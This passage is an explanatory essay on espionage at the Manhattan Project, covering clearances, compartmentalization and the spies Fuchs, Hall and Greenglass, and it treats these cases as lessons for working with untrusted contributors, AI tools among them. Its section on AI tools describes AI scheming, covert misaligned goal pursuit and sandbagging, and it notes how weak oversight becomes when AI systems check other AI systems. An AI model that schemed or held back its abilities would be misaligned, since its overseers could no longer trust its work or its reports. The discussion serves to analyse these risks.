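# Espionage in the Manhattan Project and the problem of integrating untrusted contributors

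## What an integrator has to trust

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist, helped build the first atomic bombs and secretly passed their design to the Soviet Union. His colleagues at Los Alamos, the American laboratory that designed the weapons, relied on his calculations throughout. *The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy* (Carr, 2020), by the laboratory's senior historian, credits Fuchs with "a major role" in developing the type of bomb that the United States dropped on Nagasaki. Fuchs wrote several technical reports alone and others with Hans Bethe, who headed the Theoretical Division. The National Park Service's *Manhattan Project Scientists* reports that Bethe considered him "one of the most valuable men in my division" and describes Fuchs's report on blast waves as still a classic.

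The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme that produced the first atomic bombs during the Second World War, at a cost of about $2 billion. The Army Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District to run it in 1942 and spread the work across the country. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, did the weapons research; Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium; Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Important research also took place at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago (the name was a cover), where physicists ran the first sustained nuclear reaction, and at Ernest Lawrence's Radiation Laboratory in Berkeley, California. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr had said that nobody could build an atomic bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Project Sites*. The size of the workforce supports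 his remark. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, found that 125,310 people were at work at the peak in mid-1944, and estimated that about half a million, roughly one American in 250, had taken part by the end of the war. Los Alamos employed at most a couple of thousand of these people.

General Leslie Groves directed the Manhattan Project for the Army, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed Los Alamos. Both were integrators. An integrator is the person or team that joins the work of many specialists into a working whole. Groves had to get factories, laboratories and contractors to deliver things that fitted together, on time, though most of the people involved did not know what they were making. Oppenheimer had the same job on a smaller scale, with theorists, experimenters, explosives specialists and machinists.

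An integrator cannot redo the specialists' work, because there is too much of it and he lacks the skill for a good part of it. Groves could not have relied on knowing his people either. Monthly turnover among Hanford's construction workers averaged 20%, according to figures Wellerstein reproduces. Los Alamos was small enough for people to know one another, but qualified people were scarce. The physicist Rudolf Peierls, who had recruited Fuchs to the British bomb project in 1941, came to Los Alamos with the British Mission, the group of scientists Britain sent to join the work, and led a group in the Theoretical Division. *Who Invented the Trinity Nuclear Test's Christy Gadget?* (2021) quotes Oppenheimer's judgement that the laboratory could not have found another competent senior theorist for the post without "crippling some other phases of the work". Oppenheimer added that the group's results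 provided enough theoretical knowledge for those on the project to feel confident that the weapon was feasible. As director of the laboratory, he was therefore basing a very large decision on calculations by people he could not easily replace.

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the integrator) depends on an agent (the specialist) who knows more about the task and may have different interests. Integrators hire specialists for what they know, so an integrator can narrow the gap in knowledge but can hardly get rid of it. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) applies the same analysis to AI systems that work for people and to those that take orders from other AI systems.

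### Secrecy, soundness and effort

An integrator relies on contributors to keep secrets, do sound work, and give it their full effort. People tend to call all three "trust", but a contributor can fail badly at one while doing well at the others.

Suppose a bakery hires a pastry cook, and the owner gives him the recipes because he cannot bake without them. He works hard and his cakes are excellent, but in the evenings he sells copies of the recipes to the bakery across the street. He has failed only on secrecy, so the owner could taste every cake and learn nothing about the leak. His good baking may even protect him, since a cook who spoiled the cakes would lose his job and his access to the recipes. A different cook might keep the recipes secret but bake bad cakes, or bake forty good ones on a day when he could comfortably have baked eighty.

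The owner needs a different check for each of these. He can taste the cakes to test whether the work is sound. To find out whether the cook is giving away the recipes, he has to look at where the cook goes and whom he meets. Effort is probably the hardest to judge, because the owner has to compare what the cook did with what he could have done, and the cook is the one who knows that. An owner who has never seen anyone bake more than forty cakes in a day will think forty is a full day's work.

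Joining work together also creates some of the exposure, because specialists who know nothing of each other's problems produce parts that do not fit, and the integrator has to tell them about each other's work. At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer pressed for free communication inside the fence, and the laboratory held a weekly technical colloquium that became "an integrating force within the lab", according to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*. Groves complained that it ranged too widely over the project. He and Oppenheimer settled on admitting scientific staff and keeping technicians out, a rule that let Fuchs in. Sorting people by rank admitted the colleagues who could help the project most, but their disclosures would also be the most useful to someone else.

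Computer security has a similar three-part division. *Defining Insider Threats*, a guide from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes harm to an organisation's confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means secrecy, and integrity is close to soundness. Availability matches effort only loosely, because users notice within minutes when a computer service goes down, while the cook who holds back is harder to spot because he still turns up for work every morning.

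### Espionage, sabotage and honest error

Espionage means secretly passing protected information to an outside party. CISA defines it from the recipient's side, as covert or illicit spying to obtain confidential information for some advantage, but both definitions describe the same failure of secrecy. The original documents stay in place and the calculations stay correct, so the project continues as before, except that outsiders now share its knowledge. An integrator who cares only whether the machine will work may have no reason to notice.

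Sabotage means deliberately making work wrong, weaker or slower. It is a failure of soundness, though deliberate slowness is also partly a failure of effort. CISA describes sabotage more narrowly, as deliberate harm to an organisation's physical or virtual infrastructure, which suits a factory or a computer network. The broader meaning is better for design work, because a deliberately false result can mislead everyone who builds on it without damaging any infrastructure.

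Espionage and sabotage are different acts, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the other. Fuchs, the young physicist Theodore Hall and the Army machinist David Greenglass all spied at Los Alamos during the war, and in 2019 historians confirmed a fourth spy there, the Army technician Oscar Seborer. Their spying does not settle whether any of them also corrupted the work. A spy who wants the country he spies for to have a working bomb has some reason to want the calculations right.

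An honest error is a wrong result that nobody intended. CISA divides unintentional cases into negligence, where someone knows the rules and ignores them, and accident, where someone makes a mistake. A wrong number does the same damage to a design whether it came from malice, negligence or accident, but the three can't be treated as one problem of quality control, because much ordinary checking depends on the cooperation of the person who made the error. Someone who has made an honest mistake usually has no wish to protect it. He answers questions about the calculation, hands over his notes and is often relieved when a colleague finds the mistake. A saboteur would not cooperate, or would only seem to.

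An untrusted contributor is a person, supplier or tool whose work an integrator uses although nobody has established that the contributor is honest. A large project could not run without untrusted contributors. Most of them are presumably honest, but the integrator does not know which ones.

### AI tools as contributors

An AI system can now do project work that a specialist used to do, such as writing software, proposing a design, or checking a calculation. A narrow AI tool is an AI system that people use for one bounded job. The term covers two rather different things that are easy to confuse.

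One kind of narrow system is trained only for its job. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term "narrow AI" for this kind, designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as playing chess or classifying species of animals. A chess program can only play chess, so there is not much else to worry about. The other kind is a general model, like those behind the popular chatbots, that someone has assigned to a single job, such as checking the units of measurement in engineering reports. In ordinary use it may be hard to tell from a tool trained only to check units. But it can still write software and compose a persuasive letter, and it may be able to work out a good deal about the project from the reports it reads. It is narrow only because of the instructions and permissions people have given it, so its narrowness is itself a safeguard that could fail.

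The boundary between narrow and general-purpose systems is sometimes blurred. AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structure of biological molecules, looks narrow to most outsiders, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* classes it as general-purpose because researchers can adapt such models to a variety of tasks. Anyone who hopes to make a large job safer by dividing it among many narrow tools has to ask which kind of narrowness the plan depends on.

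For an integrator, scheming means that an AI system pretends to share its users' aims while covertly pursuing others. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), written with the evaluation group Apollo Research, compares it to a stock trader who breaks the law to earn more and hides the evidence. A trader who hides it well seems to an onlooker as law-abiding as an honest trader and better at the job.

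Researchers define scheming differently. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) requires both misalignment, meaning that the system's goals differ from what its developers or deployers intend, and covertness, meaning that it hides its activities, aims or abilities from human oversight. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* omits covertness and defines scheming broadly as the pursuit of misaligned goals. The stricter definition is the useful one for an integrator, because people can see when a tool is openly doing the wrong task and replace it.

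The choice of definition also changes what a count means. Shaffer Shane and colleagues searched more than 183,000 transcripts that users had posted on the social network X, and identified 698 "scheming-related" incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. That category includes misalignment without concealment and concealment without misalignment, so the count includes incidents that fall short of scheming. It does show that misalignment and concealment occur in ordinary use as well as in laboratory tests.

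Scheming is a possible cause of failures in secrecy, soundness and effort, rather than a fourth kind of failure. A scheming system might leak information, corrupt a result or hold back. Researchers call it "sandbagging" when an AI system holds back to conceal what it can do. The system's testers are then like the owner who has never seen more than forty cakes. Much bad AI output can be explained without scheming. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes fabricated facts, flawed code and misleading advice as reliability problems, and these are the closest AI equivalent to honest error.

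Official guidance on insiders is still written about people. CISA defines an insider as a person who has or had authorised access to an organisation's resources, or knowledge of them. The agency added material on AI when it revised its main insider guide in September 2026. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the additions cover people's use of AI to manipulate or deceive, but do not assess the technology's role in insider incidents more broadly. An AI tool with a login and a place in the design process falls outside CISA's definition, although it has much the same access as a human engineer.

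### Safeguards that depend on honesty

The bomb worked, but that does not show that the wartime project's many safeguards would have coped with a contributor who wanted it to fail. Historians, and any project that takes on AI tools, have to ask which safeguards depend on contributors being honest about their work and which would still work if some of them were not.

A signed promise is one of the safeguards that depend on the signer's honesty. Fuchs signed Britain's Official Secrets Act, a pledge not to disclose state secrets, after he became a British citizen in August 1942, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Klaus Fuchs*. By the dates in the Department of Energy's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project (1940-1945)*, he had already offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941 and begun passing information soon afterwards. The pledge did not stop him,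 though it gave prosecutors something to charge him with in 1950.

The woven-wire fence around the technical area at Los Alamos, nine and a half feet high, did not depend on the honesty of anyone outside it, but it did not stop a physicist with the right badge. At the Trinity test of July 1945, the first explosion of a nuclear device, everyone present would have known if the device had failed, whether because of sabotage or a tired theorist's mistake. The explosion confirmed that the design worked, but it did not reveal that Fuchs, who was there, had been handing the design to a courier.

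Sorting safeguards in this way gets harder when AI tools do some of the checking as well as some of the work. People are prone to what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls automation bias, the habit of relying on automated systems without enough scrutiny, so a person who signs off a machine's results may add less protection than it appears to on an organisation chart. Another machine may already have checked those results, and that machine is an untrusted contributor too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their own safety work and oversight.

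## How the Manhattan Project decided whom to trust, 1942 to 1945

The scientists who ran American atomic research handed their work to the Army in 1942 partly because they expected the Army to keep secrets better than they could. The Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency under the engineer Vannevar Bush that had run the research until then, already checked its employees and limited what each could know. That was enough for a modest research programme, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. Then the project began signing contracts with industrial firms and hiring tens of thousands of people. Groves built a separate security organisation, with eleven branch offices from New York to Pasadena, and brought the Army's counterintelligence work on the project into it.

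### Checks, compartments and watchers

A new employee needed a clearance, which is official permission to see secret information, granted after a background check. Most people went through only a routine check. If it turned up something worrying, or too little information to judge, counterintelligence agents did a more thorough one. The people they checked again were typically scientists and technicians who had recently arrived from abroad, especially from countries under Axis control.

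Under the policy of compartmentalization, even people with clearance received only the information their own jobs required. The regulations put employees into small teams and forbade each team to inspect or discuss the work of the others. Bush's agency had applied compartmentalization mainly to research, but the Army applied it to nearly everything. Officials cut up factory blueprints so that nobody handling one piece could work out the whole, and plant managers split their orders for raw materials among several suppliers. Workers at one Oak Ridge plant received a plausible but false explanation of what they were making. The physicist Henry Smyth, who ran two divisions, joked that the rules forbade him to talk to himself, as Wellerstein (2013) relates in *The worst of the Manhattan Project leaks*.

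Laboratories could exchange information only under written agreements. In June 1943 Groves, Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, the director of the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago, worked out one for Chicago and Los Alamos. It named the people who could take part and excluded whole subjects, including weapons and timetables. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

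Censors read some 370 newspapers and 70 magazines for anything that might give the project away. In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium. The request was voluntary, and Groves had hesitated over it because he feared it would do more harm than good. In March 1944 John Raper, a columnist for the *Cleveland Press*, came back from a holiday in New Mexico and published an article that named Los Alamos and Oppenheimer and repeated a rumour that the laboratory was developing a beam to stop the engines of German aircraft. Wellerstein writes that Groves considered having Raper drafted and sent to the Pacific, until he learned that Raper was in his sixties. At Los Alamos, censors had been reading personal letters since December 1943, with the residents' knowledge.

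When suspected espionage cases seemed to be increasing in 1943, Groves picked counterintelligence men to work undercover in the project's offices, laboratories and plants. Surveillance squads followed suspects outside, using telephoto cameras and hidden recorders. They posed as tourists, painters and gamblers, and one agent worked as a hotel clerk for more than two years, according to Aftergood's *"Ingenuity" Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage* (2014). The leading scientists had bodyguards who also served as their drivers. Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and the physicist Enrico Fermi had them almost continuously. The agents protecting Niels Bohr reported that he and his son were so absent-minded that an agent had to save them from a car, according to Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*.

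Surveillance squads, unlike signed promises, did not depend on a person's honesty, but they could follow only people whom somebody had thought to suspect. For everyone else, the project relied mostly on goodwill. According to the Army's official history of the project, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014), people kept quiet largely out of "patriotism, loyalty to the fighting men" and a wish to surprise the enemy. Compartmentalization made it harder to appeal to these motives, since security officers had to ask workers to guard a secret without telling them what it was.

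### Risk against value

Some of the scientists the project most needed had political views that worried the security officers. The project's leaders weighed the risk each person posed against what he could contribute. Groves later recalled that finishing the bomb took priority over everything else in clearance decisions, and that "speed of accomplishment was paramount".

Bush had reasoned in a similar way before the Army took over. In February 1942 the Navy refused to clear Compton because he had signed petitions that it considered too radical. Bush overruled the Navy. He argued that the press was already speculating a good deal about atomic energy, so it might be better to bring a doubtful physicist inside, swear him to secrecy and watch him than to leave him outside and free to talk. He thought that if a bomb came to look practical, the government might do well to take in nearly every physicist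 in the country who knew the subject.

Oppenheimer had only an interim clearance when Groves chose him to direct Los Alamos in February 1943. During the 1930s he had joined several Communist-front organisations and given money to Communist-supported causes, though he had never joined the party. His wife, brother and sister-in-law were former members, and Groves knew all this. That spring Lieutenant Colonel Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, began investigating suspected Soviet espionage at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, and several suspects turned out to be associates of Oppenheimer.

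On 29 June Pash reported that Oppenheimer "may still be connected with the Communist Party". He wrote that the Army could replace Oppenheimer or train a deputy who could take his place, but recommended keeping him. He wanted Groves to call Oppenheimer to Washington, explain the Espionage Act to him and make clear that the government knew about his affiliations. Pash expected Oppenheimer to cooperate with any plan that left him in charge, because he would want to protect his reputation and the honour that success would bring. Pash also proposed assigning him two trained counterintelligence men as bodyguards, supposedly to protect him from Axis agents, who would also keep a check on him.

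Groves visited Los Alamos and on 15 July ordered that Oppenheimer receive his clearance. A few days later he confirmed it in writing, "irrespective of the information which you have concerning Mr. Oppenheimer", and added that Oppenheimer was "absolutely essential to the project". Four years later he wrote to the Secretary of War that no agency responsible only for military security would have cleared him. He was probably right, because such an agency would be blamed for a leak but not for a late bomb, and so had good reason to refuse. Groves had to answer for both. In the same letter he said that he had studied the record and thought Oppenheimer fundamentally loyal, though his 1943 order gave only Oppenheimer's value to the project as a reason.

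Within weeks Oppenheimer gave the security officers another reason to worry. In August he told Pash that a friend at the University of California had been acting as a go-between for Soviet officials and people at the Berkeley laboratory, but he refused to name the friend until Groves ordered him to. The friend was Haakon Chevalier, who taught Romance languages, and the university soon dismissed him. The National Counterintelligence Center considers it unlikely that Chevalier ever passed on any secrets. A spy would hardly have volunteered the warning, but Oppenheimer had also decided for himself how much to tell the Army.

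### The admission of Fuchs

According to MI5, Britain's domestic security service, Fuchs joined the German Communist Party as a young man and fled to Britain in 1933, when the Nazis came to power. By 1941, when Peierls wanted him for the British bomb project, the British government knew that reports by the Gestapo, the Nazi secret police, had named him as a Communist. The government had no way to check these reports, according to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which investigated the atomic spies after Fuchs's arrest. A Gestapo report was also awkward evidence, because many refugees had come to Britain to escape the Gestapo.

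*'What did you do to them Klaus?'* (Kassimeris and Price, 2023) reports that MI5 had concerns about Fuchs, but Peierls vouched for him and he got his clearance. Officials had first told Peierls that he could employ Fuchs but could not tell him what the work was for. Peierls recalled replying that Fuchs would be useless to him unless Fuchs knew exactly what they were trying to do, and that there was "no half-way house" (quoted by Spartacus Educational). This was a serious objection to compartmentalization, because a theorist has to know what question he is answering, whereas a machinist can make a part from a drawing without knowing where it goes.

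The British made much the same trade-off as Groves. Kassimeris and Price found that a significant number of scientists with Communist beliefs received wartime clearance that they would not have got in peacetime. But the British do not seem to have studied the risk closely in Fuchs's case. Reynolds (2003) reports in *How atom spy slipped security net* that MI5 files released that year show the service repeatedly failed to investigate him properly.

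Fuchs came to the United States in late 1943 with the British Mission. In the Quebec Agreement that August, the American, British and Canadian governments had promised to work together on atomic energy, but the agreement did not cover security clearance. Britain assured Groves that its own security service had cleared everyone in the Mission. The Manhattan District accepted this without asking what evidence supported it because, as the Joint Committee put it, the United Kingdom was a sovereign nation. The District had a second, more thorough check for people like Fuchs, a German-born scientist newly arrived from abroad, but it accepted the British assurance in place of that check.

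The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) did not investigate Fuchs either. In April 1943 it had agreed with the Army to leave everyone connected with the project alone unless military intelligence asked for help. The Manhattan District gave the FBI Fuchs's name in March 1944 only because the FBI had asked who was in the British Mission. In August the District added that he was moving to Los Alamos. The District never asked the FBI to investigate Fuchs or any other member of the Mission.

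The Joint Committee partly blamed the FBI's exclusion. The FBI might not have done better, since Fuchs had spent most of his life in Germany, where no American could make inquiries during the war. But he had a married sister in the United States, and investigators knew by 1949 that her husband had been a member of the Communist Party in Cambridge, Massachusetts. American investigators might have found that out in 1944, but they would have learned little from Fuchs's behaviour. He was known for obeying security rules scrupulously, and he avoided talking about politics without drawing attention to it.

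The committee thought the main explanation was the pressure of a war fought by three partners. Almost all the American scientists agreed that the bomb would have come materially later without their British and Canadian colleagues. Weighing risk against value may therefore have favoured admitting the British Mission as a group, but nobody on the American side did this for Fuchs individually. Groves had a thick file on Oppenheimer when he decided to take the risk of employing him, but he relied on the British government's assurance about Fuchs.

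### Open talk inside the fence

Los Alamos was the major exception to compartmentalization. Oppenheimer accepted tight controls between the laboratory and the outside world so that its scientists could talk freely among themselves. Wellerstein reads Oppenheimer's memorandum of June 1943 as an attempt at a compromise between Groves's compartments and the complete openness that most of the scientists wanted. The memorandum gave people access to written material if it would help them work more effectively or keep secrets more easily, since a person who does not know which facts are secret may reveal one by accident. Group leaders could share particular pieces of information with their people, and division leaders could recommend general access for anyone with a proper clearance.

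Los Alamos veteran Ben Diven recalled that hundreds of staff members attended the weekly colloquium and that Oppenheimer insisted everything could be discussed there (quoted in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Innovation Through Teamwork*). When Groves objected, Oppenheimer defended the colloquium as good for morale, according to the Department of Energy. People who were cut off from their families and couldn't say where they were could at least learn what their work was for. Groves still banned discussion of engineering details at Chicago and Oak Ridge and of production schedules, which Los Alamos badly needed.

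Controls between the laboratory and the outside world were strict. At first, residents could leave the area only in emergencies. The rules were relaxed in the autumn of 1944, but Santa Fe and Albuquerque stayed off limits. Army security men watched the nearby towns. Inside the laboratory, the scientists were careless with documents, and night patrols collected about thirty unlocked ones a week. Oppenheimer worried about this mainly because it might give the Army an excuse to take over the laboratory's security.

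These arrangements relied almost entirely on clearance. Once a scientist was cleared, the laboratory helped him learn whatever he wanted. Stricter compartmentalization would have kept some information from Fuchs, but probably less than one might expect, because before he moved to Los Alamos he had been one of three British scientists with complete access to research at Columbia University on a method of enriching uranium. Compartmentalization also did not always work. As a technician, Greenglass was not allowed into the colloquium, but his later testimony indicates that he could find out far more than his duties required.

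### The argument over compartmentalization

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He thought each man should know everything he needed for his job and nothing else. He also believed this sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting". In his view, the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy anyone's curiosity.

The physicist Leo Szilard told a committee of Congress after the war that compartmentalization had kept the scientists from realising that they could produce enough uranium-235 for bombs. They could have had it eighteen months earlier, he said, but "the two two's were in a different compartment". On another occasion he complained that the policy did not work very well, because important matters leaked through anyway. Edward Condon, a physicist from the Westinghouse company, left Los Alamos after a month. He found the security policy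 morbidly depressing and compared the work to doing an extremely difficult job "with three hands tied behind your back".

Nobody can check Szilard's figure of eighteen months, and he was among the policy's fiercest critics. The milder complaints that people close to Groves made at the time are better evidence that the policy slowed the work. Compton suggested in December 1942 that more of the responsible people should be free of compartmentalization. Richard Tolman, Groves's scientific adviser, worried in June 1943 that the rules for Chicago and Los Alamos might be too strict. The British complained that the Americans used the policy as an excuse to keep things from them.

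James Franck, a German-born physicist, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had been unrelenting about secrecy and that "they had to be". But he thought the secrecy had wasted much talent and caused "the loss of precious time".

Groves and his critics were partly talking about different kinds of work. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg, 1995) describes Groves as seeing the scientists' contribution as one of many critical components. Most of his workforce built or ran factories, and an operator at Oak Ridge could do his job well without knowing what the plant produced. Szilard was thinking of researchers, who often cannot tell in advance which of their colleagues' results they will need. Groves's claim about efficiency is plausible for the factories, but his agreement to the colloquium at Los Alamos is hard to reconcile with a belief that scientists worked best knowing as little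 as possible.

Compartmentalization reduced the number of people who could do great harm. The Joint Committee counted about 200,000 participants in the three countries, far fewer than Wellerstein's estimate for the United States alone. It judged that only a few hundred of them could have given the Soviet Union sweeping information. But Soviet intelligence had little use for the others and concentrated on well-placed insiders, including Fuchs, who had volunteered.

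### What the system caught and what it missed

In February 1943 American investigators learned that Soviet officials were getting information from the Berkeley laboratory. A leading West Coast Communist had told a party member who worked there to keep his job to find out about the secret research. Other party members passed what he and others learned to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. The laboratory dismissed the suspects, and the Army drafted those it could and gave them harmless postings where it could watch them. In another case there about a year later, the laboratory discharged a scientist who had met Soviet consular officials. The National Counterintelligence Center presents these accounts as fact, but in 1951 the Joint Committee still listed the charges of a Communist cell at Berkeley among allegations that no court had tested.

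The best-documented case is Clarence Hiskey, a chemist at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago. *The Untold Story of the First U.S.-Based Nuclear Spy* (Klehr and Haynes, 2023) reconstructs it from FBI files and Russian documents. Before Hiskey joined the secret work, former professors had told Army investigators that he was "an out-and-out Red", but the project hired him anyway. In 1944 agents saw him meeting Arthur Adams, a Soviet military intelligence officer living in New York under a false identity. The Army used Hiskey's reserve commission to call him up and sent him to a base in Canada near the Arctic Circle. On the way, an investigator searched his luggage and found seven pages of top-secret notes.

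The Army could have prosecuted Hiskey for the notes but chose not to, because a trial would have drawn attention to the project. It did not want Adams charged with espionage either, and he escaped to the Soviet Union in 1946. The project's secrecy also protected the spies, since those caught usually just lost their jobs. Klehr and Haynes conclude that Hiskey had apparently been helping Adams since 1941, though nobody knows exactly what Hiskey gave him.

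Agents handled more than 1,500 cases of information reaching unauthorised people, and about 100 of suspected espionage. A *New York Times* report that Batvinis (2014) reproduced in *Espionage Threatened the Manhattan Project, Declassified Report Says* calls the espionage cases "confirmed", but the official history, as FAS quotes it, says "suspected". Most of the leaks were accidents. In 1943 several Protestant ministers in the South preached about the terrible energy in tiny quantities of uranium-235, and investigators traced the sermons to a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago. Employees who had talked too freely usually got a reprimand and a warning about the Espionage Act.

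The agents had good reason to follow up every leak, because loose talk might have been a sign of something worse. But the 1,500 cases measure only how much people talked. Fuchs handed papers to a courier and said nothing about it to anyone who might have reported him.

The Berkeley investigation had shown by early 1943 that the Soviet Union was after the bomb, so a failure to realise this, which the *Times* report blames, can't be the whole explanation. The Joint Committee pointed out that security officers also had to hide the project's existence from Germany and Japan. That meant keeping every employee from talking, however little he knew, which left less effort for screening the few who knew a great deal. Greenglass had joined the Young Communist League at sixteen and had mixed with Communists until the Army called him up and posted him to Los Alamos. The project's agents did not learn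 of the spying there until after the war.

According to the official history, quick action in each case was believed to have "prevented the passing of any substantial amount of Project information". Aftergood dates the text to 1944, while the *Times* report dates it to December 1945. The later date fits better because Groves commissioned the history only in late 1944, according to the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*, and because Gizmodo reports that it includes the case of a naval lieutenant who wondered aloud about the atomic bomb at a dinner party in March 1945. The claim about quick action may have been written before the volume was finished, but it was wrong in either year. It was also hard to reconcile with what investigators already knew, since by April 1944 the Soviet agent working on the Chicago laboratory had obtained considerable technical information and passed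 it to the consulate in New York.

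## What Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass did, 1941 to 1949

Groves's security men never caught a spy at Los Alamos. Klaus Fuchs, a senior theorist, Theodore Hall, a junior physicist, and David Greenglass, a machinist, worked there at the same time. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, calls such people "moles", volunteers who did more or less their normal jobs while working for two masters. They weren't trained intelligence officers. The project had hired them because it needed their work, and that work gave them access to the information the Soviet Union wanted.

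### Klaus Fuchs

Fuchs was twenty-nine when Peierls hired him for the British bomb project in 1941. He had a PhD in physics from Bristol and a second doctorate from Edinburgh. In 1940 Britain interned him as an enemy alien and shipped him to Canada, where he taught theoretical physics to a fellow internee, the biologist Max Perutz, who later wrote about him in the *London Review of Books*. According to Spartacus Educational, the government released him after scientists protested that his skills were going to waste.

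Fuchs approached Soviet intelligence himself. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project*, the US Energy Department's history, dates his offer to late 1941, while the British National Archives' catalogue entry *Klaus Fuchs, atom spy* dates it to 1942. In January 1950 he dictated a statement to the MI5 interrogator William Skardon, and part of it appears in the National Archives' *Klaus Fuchs confesses*. He said he had meant only to tell the Russians that work on an atomic bomb was going on, but they asked for more details and he agreed to supply them.

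In Britain, Fuchs reported to Soviet military intelligence through Ursula Beurton, a German Communist. When he sailed for New York with the British Mission in late 1943, military intelligence handed him over to the state security service, the forerunner of the KGB. The historian John Earl Haynes describes the plan for Fuchs's first meeting with his contact there in *John Earl Haynes's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2017). Fuchs was to wait at a given address with a book in one hand and a tennis ball in the other. His contact would wear gloves and carry a third glove. The state security officers who inherited the plan complained to each other that they couldn't think of a dumber one.

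It worked anyway. The man with three gloves was Harry Gold, an American chemist who already collected papers from several industrial spies. The authorities watched both weapons scientists and Soviet officials, so a meeting between them would have drawn attention. Gold was useful because nobody was watching him. According to Wellerstein, Gold took little money and wasn't especially radical, but he badly wanted people's approval.

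Fuchs's official job in New York was to work on the theory of the gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which separated the rare form of uranium that a bomb needs from the common form. Karl Cohen, who headed the theorists on the American side, told the FBI in 1950 that he had considered Fuchs his counterpart. They met many times, including at conferences that Groves attended. Manson Benedict, who worked for Kellex, the company designing the plant, remembered meeting Fuchs about eight times to discuss its process design. According to a 2020 article by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, Fuchs helped design the plant's control system.

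The information Fuchs passed on at this stage was closely tied to his job. He told Skardon that he had at first concentrated on the product of his own work, and one surviving piece of evidence supports him. A British Mission report he had written reached Soviet intelligence in June 1944, and it later helped the FBI identify him. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy complained in 1951 that people thought of him only as a betrayer of weapons data, when he had also given away the theory behind the one production method that Oak Ridge still used.

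Fuchs moved to Los Alamos in August 1944 and stayed until June 1946. He joined Peierls's group in the Theoretical Division, which worked on the theory of implosion, the method of setting off the plutonium bomb. According to Perutz, Oppenheimer drew Fuchs into discussions on every side of the project, so he became better informed than most of the other scientists. Bethe told the FBI that Fuchs had never tried to get confidential information out of his colleagues. He said Fuchs knew as much as anyone and did not have to ask many questions to know what was going on.

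When Fuchs moved, the KGB lost contact with him for some months because nobody had told Gold where he had gone. The two men regained contact when Fuchs visited his sister in Massachusetts, and Gold then travelled to Santa Fe, New Mexico, to meet him. The physicist Richard Feynman told the FBI that it would have been easy for Fuchs to go there.

From Los Alamos, Fuchs passed on the design principle of the plutonium bomb, a disclosure he called "the worst I have done". According to the Joint Committee, he also passed on extensive written data about the Oak Ridge process and the weapons work, and later about British research. He knew of plans for improved weapons and of early thinking about the hydrogen bomb.

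Fuchs's colleagues had plenty of chances to hear his opinions, but almost none of them did. Feynman, who thought Fuchs would probably have called him his closest friend, said they talked nearly every night about subjects such as politics, security, and the exchange of scientific data between nations. He could not remember what Fuchs thought about any of it. Victor Weisskopf, another theorist, remembered that when Peierls criticised the Russians, Fuchs would answer that there was another side to it.

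Martin Deutsch, a physicist who often had Fuchs to his home, described long arguments at Los Alamos in 1944 and 1945 about whether to tell the Russians everything. Some scientists held that if Washington was too foolish to do it, they should do it themselves. Deutsch recalled that almost everyone took part and that Fuchs was the only man he knew who stayed out, so a security officer listening for disloyal talk would have had more reason to suspect almost anyone else.

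In 1950 Fuchs explained to Skardon how he had kept up friendships while spying. "I used my Marxist philosophy to establish in my mind two separate compartments," he said, in a passage that Wellerstein quotes. In one he made friends, helped people and was the kind of man he wanted to be. The other stepped in whenever he came near to giving himself away, so he could forget about it and still rely on it. He called this "controlled schizophrenia". Groves's compartmentalization separated people from one another and did not address a division within one person's mind. Fuchs was describing his friendships, and did not say in that passage whether he had kept his calculations honest.

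Fuchs's motive was political. His confession, which the prosecutor read out in court in February 1950, expressed complete confidence in Soviet policy (Stars and Stripes, 1950). He had believed that the Western allies were deliberately letting Germany and Russia fight each other. When Peierls visited him in prison and asked why he had done it, Fuchs replied that no single country should own what scientists had learned about the atom, and that everyone should benefit from it (National Park Service). The first explanation fits his conduct better than this more generous-sounding one, since he shared the knowledge with only one government. He also took £100 from the Russians in 1946, which is very little for what he had given them.

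After the war Fuchs became head of theoretical physics at Harwell, Britain's atomic research laboratory, and kept spying. His work there was so important to the British bomb that his biographer Frank Close wonders whether he would have been knighted if he had not been discovered, according to a review in Physics World. But Fuchs was losing confidence in the Soviet Union and became selective about what he handed over. He met his contact for the last time in February or March 1949.

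### Theodore Hall

Hall graduated from Harvard at eighteen, and his professors recommended him to the Manhattan Project. He learned the project's purpose only when he reached Los Alamos. He was the youngest scientist there and worked on the plutonium bomb. At nineteen, he decided to give its secrets to the Soviet Union.

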